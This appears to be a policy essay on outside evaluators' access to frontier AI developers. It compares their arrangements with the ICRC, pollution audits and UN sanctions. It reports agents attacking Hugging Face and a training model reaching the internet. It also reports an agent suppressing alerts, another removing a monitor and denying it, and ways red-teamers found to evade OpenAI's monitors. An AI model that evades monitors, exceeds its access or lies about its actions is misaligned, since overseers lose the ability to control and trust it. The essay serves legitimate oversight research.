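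The scores fit both theories of compliance. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments were often vaguely worded, so some companies may not have known what they had to do, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The pledges were also shallow. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that never built such a model had promised very little.

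Telling the theories apart requires knowing what the companies would have done without the pledges, which Wang and colleagues could not determine from public documents. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it and whether they changed their practices. They also want future commitments to state what evidence would show that they had been kept.

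Newer assessments suggest that companies have been loosening some of their promises. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and the companies' answers to a survey. The Korean journalist 민 (2026) reports in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

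The grades depend heavily on FLI's priorities, and Mistral objected that the criteria did not suit a company that publishes its models. FLI also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the evaluators as calling this "moving the goalposts".

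FLI describes all four leading companies as moving towards weaker red lines. A company that replaces "we will stop" with "we may consider stopping" has made a promise that is very easy to keep. Some revisions may be justified, because a threshold from 2023 may have been badly drawn or engineers may have since found a better way to manage the risk. But if such learning explained all the changes, some red lines would probably have become stricter. The weakening is roughly what Downs and his colleagues would predict as models approach the point where the original promises become hard to keep.

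*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety rules from 0% to 100% on each criterion, so it can detect changes to the rules that a compliance check would miss. It scores a promise that a company "may consider" something lower than a firm commitment. It also allows for companies that promise little in public but let an outside auditor verify what they do. This exception is reasonable because a verified practice is worth more than a promise no one has checked, but it makes the assessment of these companies depend on the auditor.

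### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitors

An outside review of OpenAI shows in more detail what happens after evaluators report a flaw. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, for which METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI. David Rein of METR had done similar work at Anthropic. The two reviewers wanted to know how much of its internal agents' work OpenAI's monitors covered, and whether an agent could in principle disable or deceive the monitors.

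The monitor is an AI model that reads what agents do and refers suspicious behaviour to people. The visitors could read OpenAI's code, its internal documents and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the activity of agents built on OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* defines these as models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Coverage was 99.2% for Codex agents, but when the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning at all.

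According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the monitor missed about 10% of the Codex activity eligible for monitoring from May to July because it skipped occasions when an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work. It also waited until an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that kept working could have postponed the check indefinitely. Rein and Kaufman could not determine whether any agent had done so. They also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions, and another for Codex agents to get past their restrictions and do anything their user could do.

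OpenAI received a 61-page report and told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. The two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI's statement is encouraging because it covers the serious flaws as well as the easy ones. However, the exercise ended in August, and an outsider would have to return and repeat the attacks to confirm that they no longer work. For the same reason, the ICRC enters a prison only if it is allowed to make repeat visits.

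OpenAI later expanded its monitoring. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four automated layers. Probes inside the model check for worrying patterns, a second model reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can then read the whole record. In sensitive cases, the fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs before alerting a person. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

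OpenAI tested the new system by replaying its records of the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. As Diario TI points out, OpenAI did the reconstruction itself, and no independent validation has been published. Engineers who know how an attack unfolded also have an advantage in building a system to catch it.

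An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody planned it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened containment. Two months earlier, its agents had attacked Hugging Face during tests on which OpenAI was not running these monitors.

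It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the review. OpenAI was already changing the system when Rein and Kaufman arrived, and they did not assess the changes in progress. The company has described the expansion as following the Hugging Face attack. It also said, according to The Straits Times, that the review's findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system", which suggests that the attack prompted the expansion and the evaluators improved the details. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had spotted the memory gap before the review but fixed it only while the evaluators were there. The fix may have been due that month anyway, or the presence of outsiders may have made it a higher priority.

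The largest sacrifice also followed problems that OpenAI had found itself. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". He had also moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitors. These decisions count against a simple version of Downs' theory in which companies take only precautions that require little sacrifice. They do not show that an evaluator can stop a developer that wants to continue, because Altman himself thought it was a good time to slow down.

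### Findings that waited

In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had switched off safety measures while doing ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes both cases. One agent told a subordinate agent to suppress the alerts that would have gone to people. The other removed a monitor and then denied it when the user asked. In several other cases, an agent had launched new work with monitoring turned off, a problem OpenAI was still fixing.

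Rein and Kaufman had found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. The public accounts do not connect those settings with the later cases, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI ignored a warning. The settings and the later cases may have involved separate weaknesses in a system that was changing quickly. But a company can patch every flaw an evaluator lists and still have the general problem behind them. OpenAI's remedy was to give more specific instructions to Auto-Review, an automatic check on what Codex agents may do. The evaluators had found a way past Auto-Review in the summer, so the remedy depends partly on a patch they have not tested.

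METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded in May 2026 that the internal agents of four leading developers, including OpenAI, plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an unmonitored test. Chayes and Chayes would explain the delay by saying that a general warning, even one that is easy to agree with, is hard to turn into a task for a particular team. But monitoring the test would also have taken time and computing power, and nobody outside OpenAI could require it.

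Anthropic's record is also incomplete. When METR announced the results of its review in March 2026, Anthropic had patched "some" of the weaknesses Rein had found. Some repairs take longer than others, but when an agreement sets no date for a follow-up, the public can't tell whether a repair is slow or has been abandoned.

The clearest successes concern conventional security flaws. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and AISI led to real improvements in its products and "rapid feedback loops" for fixing related vulnerabilities. The developer shares the evaluator's interest in fixing such flaws, because an attacker who takes over ChatGPT Agent harms OpenAI's own customers. Developers will probably act more slowly when a fix would delay a release or mainly protect people who aren't their customers.

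*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. The definition requires that outsiders can see what an organisation does, that a competent body can make it explain itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. Rein and Kaufman saw a great deal at OpenAI and got answers from its engineers, but they had no way of imposing consequences if the company left a flaw in place.

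### Evidence from factories

Research on pollution has tested some of these ideas with far better data than anyone has on AI. The best study of auditors is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client.

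The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff checked some of the auditors' measurements by repeating them, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants stayed under the old system, which let the researchers see what the same regulator would have achieved without the reform.

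Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. Their more honest reporting also led plants to cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate reduction relative to the differences between plants.

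This is strong evidence that findings can change behaviour, and that how auditors are chosen and paid affects whether their findings are true. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Its setting was also very different from negotiated access, because audits were compulsory and the regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. The reductions in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most reason to fear these penalties. Nobody knows whether honest audits would have reduced pollution without that threat.

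AI companies are now adopting something closer to the old Gujarat system. Under the White House Accord, each signatory hires its own external auditor, and Anthropic is paying a business partner, Accenture, to embed evaluators. An AI auditor may depend even more on pleasing each client than a pollution auditor in Gujarat did, because there are only a few frontier developers, while Gujarat had hundreds of plants from which to replace a lost client. A central fund and random assignment would be easy to copy. Repeat measurements would be harder, because two competent evaluators can honestly reach different results about the same model.

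In a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers roughly doubled the number of official inspections at randomly chosen Gujarat plants, but the plants complied only slightly more. The regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and its inspectors were already good at choosing which plants to visit. Most of the extra visits therefore found violations too small to bring a serious penalty. Adding embedded evaluators at AI companies could have a similarly small effect if nobody decides in advance which findings require action.

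American evidence on voluntary programmes is also mixed. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, after the Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside checks and no serious penalty for ignoring its rules, so a company could join for its reputation and change little.

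In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when companies keep such promises. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would look for, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel compared later compliance under different kinds of pressure from regulators. They could not assign that pressure at random, so their results are less secure than those from Gujarat.

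Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. The second result does not fit the payoff model, in which a bigger threat can only increase compliance. A manager who volunteers may regard the promise as their own, while one who signs to escape a penalty may do the minimum. Chayes and Chayes were therefore partly right about what motivates people, but inspectors still enforced the law on the facilities that volunteered. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

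They also found that facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. If the same is true of AI companies, the companies whose pledges are most needed are the least likely to keep them. xAI, which received an F in FLI's index and did not answer its survey, has an agreement with CAISI and signed the White House Accord. The F comes from a campaigning non-profit and does not show that xAI broke the law, but it is a reason to want more from xAI than signed agreements.

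## Confidential findings and public ones

After three weeks with OpenAI's monitors, METR and Redwood gave the company a long private report on the flaws they had found. Everyone else got a broad summary, which was all the two groups had agreed to publish, according to The Straits Times. Many access agreements similarly give evaluators more access in exchange for confidentiality. This works well if the company fixes the problems it hears about in private, but if it does nothing, the evaluators can't warn others without breaking their agreement.

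### Discretion and public witness

The ICRC keeps its findings confidential to protect prisoners and its own access, and because people speak more freely in private. A commander can admit to a delegate that his guards beat prisoners without giving his enemies propaganda. Courts have accepted that this confidentiality needs protection. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to let prosecutors call a former ICRC interpreter as a witness, because the ICRC had a right to keep its information out of court. AI evaluators have no such privilege, so Charnock and colleagues advise them to agree with the developer in advance on what happens if a court demands their material.

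The ICRC does not promise silence under all circumstances. In a policy it published in 2005, it reserved the right to condemn violations publicly if they met four conditions:

- The violations are major, and either repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Delegates have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
- Confidential appeals have failed to stop them.
- Publicity would be in the interest of the people affected.

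The ICRC can also take smaller steps first, such as quietly asking other governments to intervene or announcing, without describing what it has seen, that its talks with an authority are failing. If an authority publishes flattering extracts from a confidential report, the ICRC may publish the whole report.

In June 2007 the ICRC used this exception against Myanmar's military government. It said the army had forced thousands of prisoners to carry its supplies, and soldiers had killed civilians and destroyed food stocks near the Thai border. But the ICRC had stopped visiting Myanmar's prisons in late 2005, when the government would no longer accept its standard conditions, and it did not return until 2013. When it spoke out, it had little access left to lose, much less than an evaluator with desks in a developer's office has.

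Médecins sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, is more willing to speak publicly. French doctors and journalists founded it in 1971. Some of the doctors had worked for the Red Cross in Biafra during the Nigerian civil war and resented having to keep quiet about what they saw. MSF treats patients and also speaks out about mass violence its teams witness, a practice it calls *témoignage*, or bearing witness.

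Governments have punished MSF for speaking publicly. In 1985 its French section accused the Ethiopian government of using famine aid to move people south by force, and the government expelled it. Most other agencies stayed and said little. In early 2014 MSF said it had treated 22 people near the site of an alleged massacre of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. The government denied that the massacre had happened and ordered MSF to stop work. It soon let MSF resume work in the rest of the country, but for more than nine months it kept MSF's clinics closed in Rakhine state, where many Rohingya had no other doctor.

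The ICRC can keep its findings confidential partly because journalists and organisations like MSF will often say publicly what it does not. Frontier AI has less of this division of labour. METR is a party to most of the agreements whose terms are public, so the group with the most private access is also the one the public relies on to speak out.

### Who decides what the public reads

The ICRC sets its own confidentiality policy and decides when to make exceptions, but an AI evaluator is usually bound to confidentiality by a contract, so the developer decides when to make them. Reuters saw one contract with wording that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent.

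METR began with very little formal standing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and free computing. In May 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* observed that many people in AI safety believed METR regularly tested models before release, when it had apparently had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. METR had not claimed to test models regularly, but the companies may have benefited from this mistaken belief.

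More recent agreements give evaluators firmer rights to publish, though these vary a good deal.

| Assessment | What evaluators may publish | What the developer may remove | What readers learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, four developers, May 2026 | An industry-wide report, without the companies' approval | Any non-public information about itself | Only those METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
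| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | A detailed report | Any non-public information except the visit's scope and terms | Whether anything important is missing |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitors, October 2026 | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing, unless OpenAI agrees |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Narrowly defined categories | METR may challenge removals publicly |
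| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Two reports | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions |

The right to publish without approval did not make the *Frontier Risk Report* fully independent. Any of the four companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It did not push back on many redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a customer or regulator might find them very useful.

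The Hugging Face investigation involved similar compromises. METR and Redwood's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, and revised the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. METR wrote that the investigators had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected their drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions. Few auditors disclose so much about the pressure on them, and the disclosure makes the rest of the report easier to trust.

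In September 2026 Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks, and one source said its position had softened by 8 October.

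Later that month Anthropic set out three tiers of access, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports. The third tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops and desks but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models.

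SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic may reasonably want to know a new evaluator better before extending that trust, but the arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable in the review that should establish its independence.

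Under an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's careless remark, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working on site. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though such a model led the attack on Hugging Face. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn argue that the whole structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

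Much less is public about what CAISI and AISI have promised developers. AISI said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection of its results and withhold proprietary or sensitive material. It has still published some results that embarrassed a developer, including its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. CAISI no longer publishes its safety reports, and the federal review framework is secret. Some delay is justified. When CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, announcing it immediately would have helped attackers. OpenAI described the flaws in September. But the need to keep an unrepaired flaw from attackers does not justify keeping a general conclusion about a model's safety secret permanently.

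### Four kinds of disclosure, and four places to take a warning

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments. At the lowest level, the public does not learn that an assessment took place. This protects secrets and makes developers more willing to take part, but it puts no public pressure on them to fix anything. At the next level, evaluators announce who examined which developer, when and why, but publish no findings. This could be worse than disclosing nothing if people take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are sound.

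A summary report adds the main findings, the access evaluators received and their recommendations. Readers can then judge how far to trust the conclusions but cannot check the evidence. The two sides may disagree about what belongs in a summary. A developer might want to leave out a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it revealed an important weakness. A detailed report includes the evidence and reasoning, but it takes longer to prepare and is more likely to expose a vulnerability.

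Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive material, but the evaluators would control the text and state whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned the assessment's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would probably use it when the findings were worst.

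Publication does not ensure that anyone with authority acts, so evaluators also need a way to escalate serious concerns. METR's first assessment at Anthropic appears to have had no formal procedure for this. The simplest improvement would be to make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for the company's response. Warnings would then reach someone outside the team whose work the evaluators had criticised. But that employee may want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to delay a launch.

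Evaluators could take unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These bodies can overrule managers if they are independent enough to want to. The last option is to tell a government, which may be able to investigate or order a repair. Charnock and colleagues want developers to adopt the first two routes now and add the government route as assessments mature, because developers may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to officials. This plan is realistic about what companies will accept, but until the government route is added, a company's own appointees have the final say on the most serious warnings.

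### Ten days before a launch

Suppose an evaluator discovers, ten days before a launch, that a model can reliably disable the monitors meant to control it. The developer thinks the evaluator is exaggerating and does not delay the launch.

An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier could argue its case to the company but could not publish without approval. It could also resign, and if the public knew it had been working with the company, an unexplained resignation just before a launch would be a warning. An evaluator that may only confirm that an assessment took place is in a worse position, because its confirmation could reassure customers about a model it considers dangerous.

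METR's terms at Anthropic are much better, since the company cannot veto a finding about risk. But a right to publish is of limited use if the report comes out after the launch. If reports are quarterly, the chance that one falls due in a given ten-day period is only about one in nine, and checking it for trade secrets would take some of those days. The agreement would therefore need to allow urgent notices as well as quarterly reports. The ICRC's practice of announcing that talks have failed is a good example to follow, because an evaluator could say that it had raised a serious concern the developer had not resolved, without revealing how the model works.

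Apollo could report its own test results, subject to redaction. If its best evidence was an engineer's admission that the monitors had failed before, Apollo would need either OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof.

Publication matters less for a government evaluator. CAISI could tell the Commerce Department, which in June made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. AISI could tell British ministers, who would then have to persuade the developer or the American government to act. In either case, the public might never learn about the warning.

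An individual evaluator might also break the agreement and report the danger to the authorities. Whistleblower law protects this only in some cases. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees, mainly those whose work concerns critical safety risks, for telling the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These provisions probably do not cover METR's employees, because they do not work for a developer.

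American trade secrets law protects a wider group. Anyone may disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. But releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law. A large developer that broke its own published safety plan would violate SB 53, which requires it to follow the plan, but a vaguer plan leaves fewer violations to report.

The European Union's AI Office accepts reports from a broader range of people. Its whistleblower tool is open to engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). They can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Anonymity may not protect an embedded evaluator much, though, because a developer investigating a leak would have very few suspects. METR's *How we protect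 confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

Charnock and colleagues therefore want access agreements to exempt whistleblowing from confidentiality. They also want the agreements to protect evaluators from retaliation, both by the developer and by their own organisation, which could be as angry about a leak as the developer if it depends on the developer's goodwill.

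### The charge of bought credibility

Critics say developers use evaluators to gain trust. One reader of METR's Hugging Face report criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

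METR mainly risks losing access rather than money, and it could not do its most important work without developers' permission. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, although it uses a significant amount of free computing from developers. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months.

METR has nonetheless criticised a host in public. In October 2025, after reading both the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) concluded that the redactions were justified on balance, which outsiders could not have judged for themselves. It was much less satisfied with another Anthropic risk report in May 2026. METR (2026) found that the section on AI's automation of research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff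 survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October 2026, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship. However, METR was criticising an argument in a document, and it has not yet tested Anthropic's tolerance by publicly opposing a launch.

Defenders of confidential access reply that private findings can still lead to repairs, as they did at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The ICRC's visits to Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, show that such repairs can be inadequate. In October 2003 its delegates found prisoners naked in dark cells, broke off the visit to demand an explanation, and protested confidentially to the American authorities. The Americans made some improvements, but guards went on abusing prisoners over the following months. The army opened a criminal investigation only in January 2004, after a soldier,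 Joseph Darby, gave investigators photographs of the abuse.

The charge is therefore strongest where the public would have heard nothing if the findings had been bad. That was possible with the *Frontier Risk Report*, because a company with alarming results could have withdrawn without the public knowing it had taken part. The charge applies much less to METR's current terms at Anthropic. Elsewhere, evaluators could make withdrawals visible by announcing every assessment when it starts, as medical journals have required of clinical trials since 2005.

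## Voluntary access with compulsory powers in reserve

Announcing every assessment would let the public see when a developer had backed out, but somebody would still need the power to respond. A backstop is a compulsory power that a government holds in reserve in case a voluntary arrangement fails. Developers continue to admit evaluators by agreement, and officials use the power only if a developer stops doing so or ignores the evaluators' findings. Supporters of a backstop have to explain why a rarely used power would change anything, and why it would not deter developers from cooperating.

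### Two accounts of how a threat helps

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known explanation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid, with persuasion and advice at the base. If a company does not respond, officials send a formal warning, then seek a civil fine, then prosecute, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. They escalate only as far as they need to, and ease off once the company complies. Officials start with persuasion because it costs regulators little and because a company that meant to comply anyway will resent being treated as a criminal. Unwilling companies respond to persuasion because they know officials can escalate.

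Ayres and Braithwaite thought the threat of severe sanctions made persuasion more effective, but warned against having only a drastic sanction, because companies know that officials will hardly ever shut down a plant over a minor breach. The American federal government is in roughly this position with frontier developers. Its mildest tools are CAISI's agreements and the White House Accord, its most severe is the kind of export order that took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and it has little in between. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, points out that these can take years. The European Union has the full range of measures, from persuasion to severe sanctions, but only a small staff to use them.

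A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years may grow too comfortable. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted public-interest groups to see what the regulator sees, join the negotiations and be able to sue if the regulator does nothing. METR has this information for at least some companies, but it has no right to start a case. The EU's AI Act gives a limited right of this kind to businesses that build products on someone else's model. According to Mondaq, they can complain to the AI Office, which can then open an inquiry.

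The other explanation is that companies agree to regulate themselves because the state might otherwise impose something they would like less. Fritz Scharpf and other political scientists call this the shadow of hierarchy. It requires no existing law, but its effect depends on how likely companies think a law is. If a company expects a law to burden it by 100 units and puts the chance of the law at 10%, it will give up at most 10 units to prevent it. The Democrats' victory in November probably raised that chance for American developers, while President Trump's veto and his praise for "self-policing" lower it.

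In *Governance without a State: Can It Work?* (2010), Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse argued that other pressures can sometimes take the state's place where it is too weak to cast such a shadow. A foreign government or international organisation may supply the threat, for example when a mining company has to answer at home for what it does abroad. Companies may also provide security or health care themselves because disorder would otherwise stop them doing business, a threat Börzel and Risse call the shadow of anarchy. Companies may also follow social norms, particularly if they have a brand to protect.

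Australia and Britain can hope for all three from American developers, but none is dependable. The American government is the foreign government best placed to threaten the developers, and in September it asked them to make AISI wait. Fear of disorder may explain why OpenAI paused its training after its agents misbehaved, since another attack could have hurt the company badly. But a developer may suffer little when its agents harm a stranger, unlike the mining company, which suffers if its own workers fall ill. Norms work best on companies that care about their reputation for safety.

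### Getting off the United Nations' list

The UN uses negotiated agreements, backed by the threat of sanctions, to stop armies and armed groups from recruiting children. Since the early 2000s the secretary-general has published an annual list of offenders, which now also covers other abuses such as killing children and attacking schools. A party that wants to leave the list normally signs an action plan with the UN. For recruitment, this means ordering commanders to stop, releasing the children, punishing recruiters and letting UN staff into barracks to check. The UN removes the party from the list after verifying that it has carried out the plan. If the party refuses, the Security Council can freeze its leaders' assets and ban them from travelling, though only in conflicts where it has set up a sanctions regime. The Council made child recruitment a ground for sanctions in the Democratic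 Republic of the Congo in 2006.

By about 2020 more than 30 parties, most of them armed groups, had signed action plans, and about a dozen had complied fully and left the list. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement in the Philippines, signed in 2009 and left in 2017 after releasing nearly 1,900 children. Chad's army signed in 2011 but moved slowly until it wanted a place in the UN's peacekeeping force in Mali. It then completed its plan and left the list in 2014. The prospect of peacekeeping seems to have motivated the army more than the threat of sanctions.

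These changes are real, and the UN's access to barracks makes them more believable than a group's own report would. The list's contribution is less clear. The Moro front was negotiating peace with the government during the same years, and an armed group that expects to become a political party has other reasons to send children home. Most signatories had not completed their plans, and many listed parties never signed one. The UN verified about 7,400 cases of child recruitment or use in 2024, although that figure depends partly on where its monitors could work.

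Sanctions also have little effect on a commander with no foreign bank account and no wish to travel. Richer parties can threaten the UN in return. In June 2016 the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, listed the Saudi-led coalition for killing and injuring children in Yemen, then removed it within days. He said publicly that he had faced the prospect of countries cutting off money for UN programmes that helped millions of other children. The threat of enforcement is weak if the enforcer depends on the party it is supposed to threaten. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty if its government relied on a developer's models for defence.

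### A voluntary code with binding duties underneath

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to this arrangement for frontier developers. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the duties it explains are law. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

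Signatories to the code whose models pose systemic risks promise to have independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been evaluated this way. It can also do so if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also promise to give outside researchers free access to models after release, and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly.

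The developer chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge whether an exception applies, so the code shares some of the weaknesses of the old audits in Gujarat. Unlike an American pledge, the code lets the AI Office ask to see the reasoning.

Meta gains little legal freedom by not signing the code. It must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The Commission has said that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, and it can take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes it simpler to comply with the law but does not replace the law's requirements. Ayres and Braithwaite had this arrangement in mind, and most of the big developers have accepted it. But they did so before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is not yet clear whether they will stay once it does.

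### When compulsion drives the visitors out

On 4 March 2009 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, over crimes in Darfur. Within a day or so his government began expelling 13 foreign aid organisations and closed three Sudanese ones. It accused them of passing evidence to the court, which they denied. The UN estimated that they had been delivering around half of the aid in Darfur. The court had no police to arrest Bashir, and he stayed in power another ten years.

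This is the case to cite for the view that compulsion destroys cooperation. Bashir could not reach the court that had issued the warrant, but he could expel aid organisations that had no part in issuing it. Those expelled included two sections of MSF, even though MSF had a policy of not cooperating with the court. The ICRC, which the court's rules exempt from giving evidence, was able to stay. Sudan may have spared it for other reasons, but a formal and well-known separation from prosecutors is at least easier to defend than a private policy.

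The resemblance to AI is closest when the state is foreign to the developer. If Australia prosecuted OpenAI and could not make the company appear in court, OpenAI might stop talking to Australian officials and lose nothing. California is different because its courts can seize property and punish people who disobey them. OpenAI cannot expel the state, though it could still end METR's access.

Laws can also obstruct access by putting the visitor, rather than the host, at legal risk. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping listed terrorist groups, even by training them to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. In the ICRC's survey for 2025, Bamber-Zryd found that states' terrorist listings made contact with 23 armed groups impossible. Evaluators could be in a similar position if a government outlawed possession of dangerous AI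 capabilities without exempting people who test for them.

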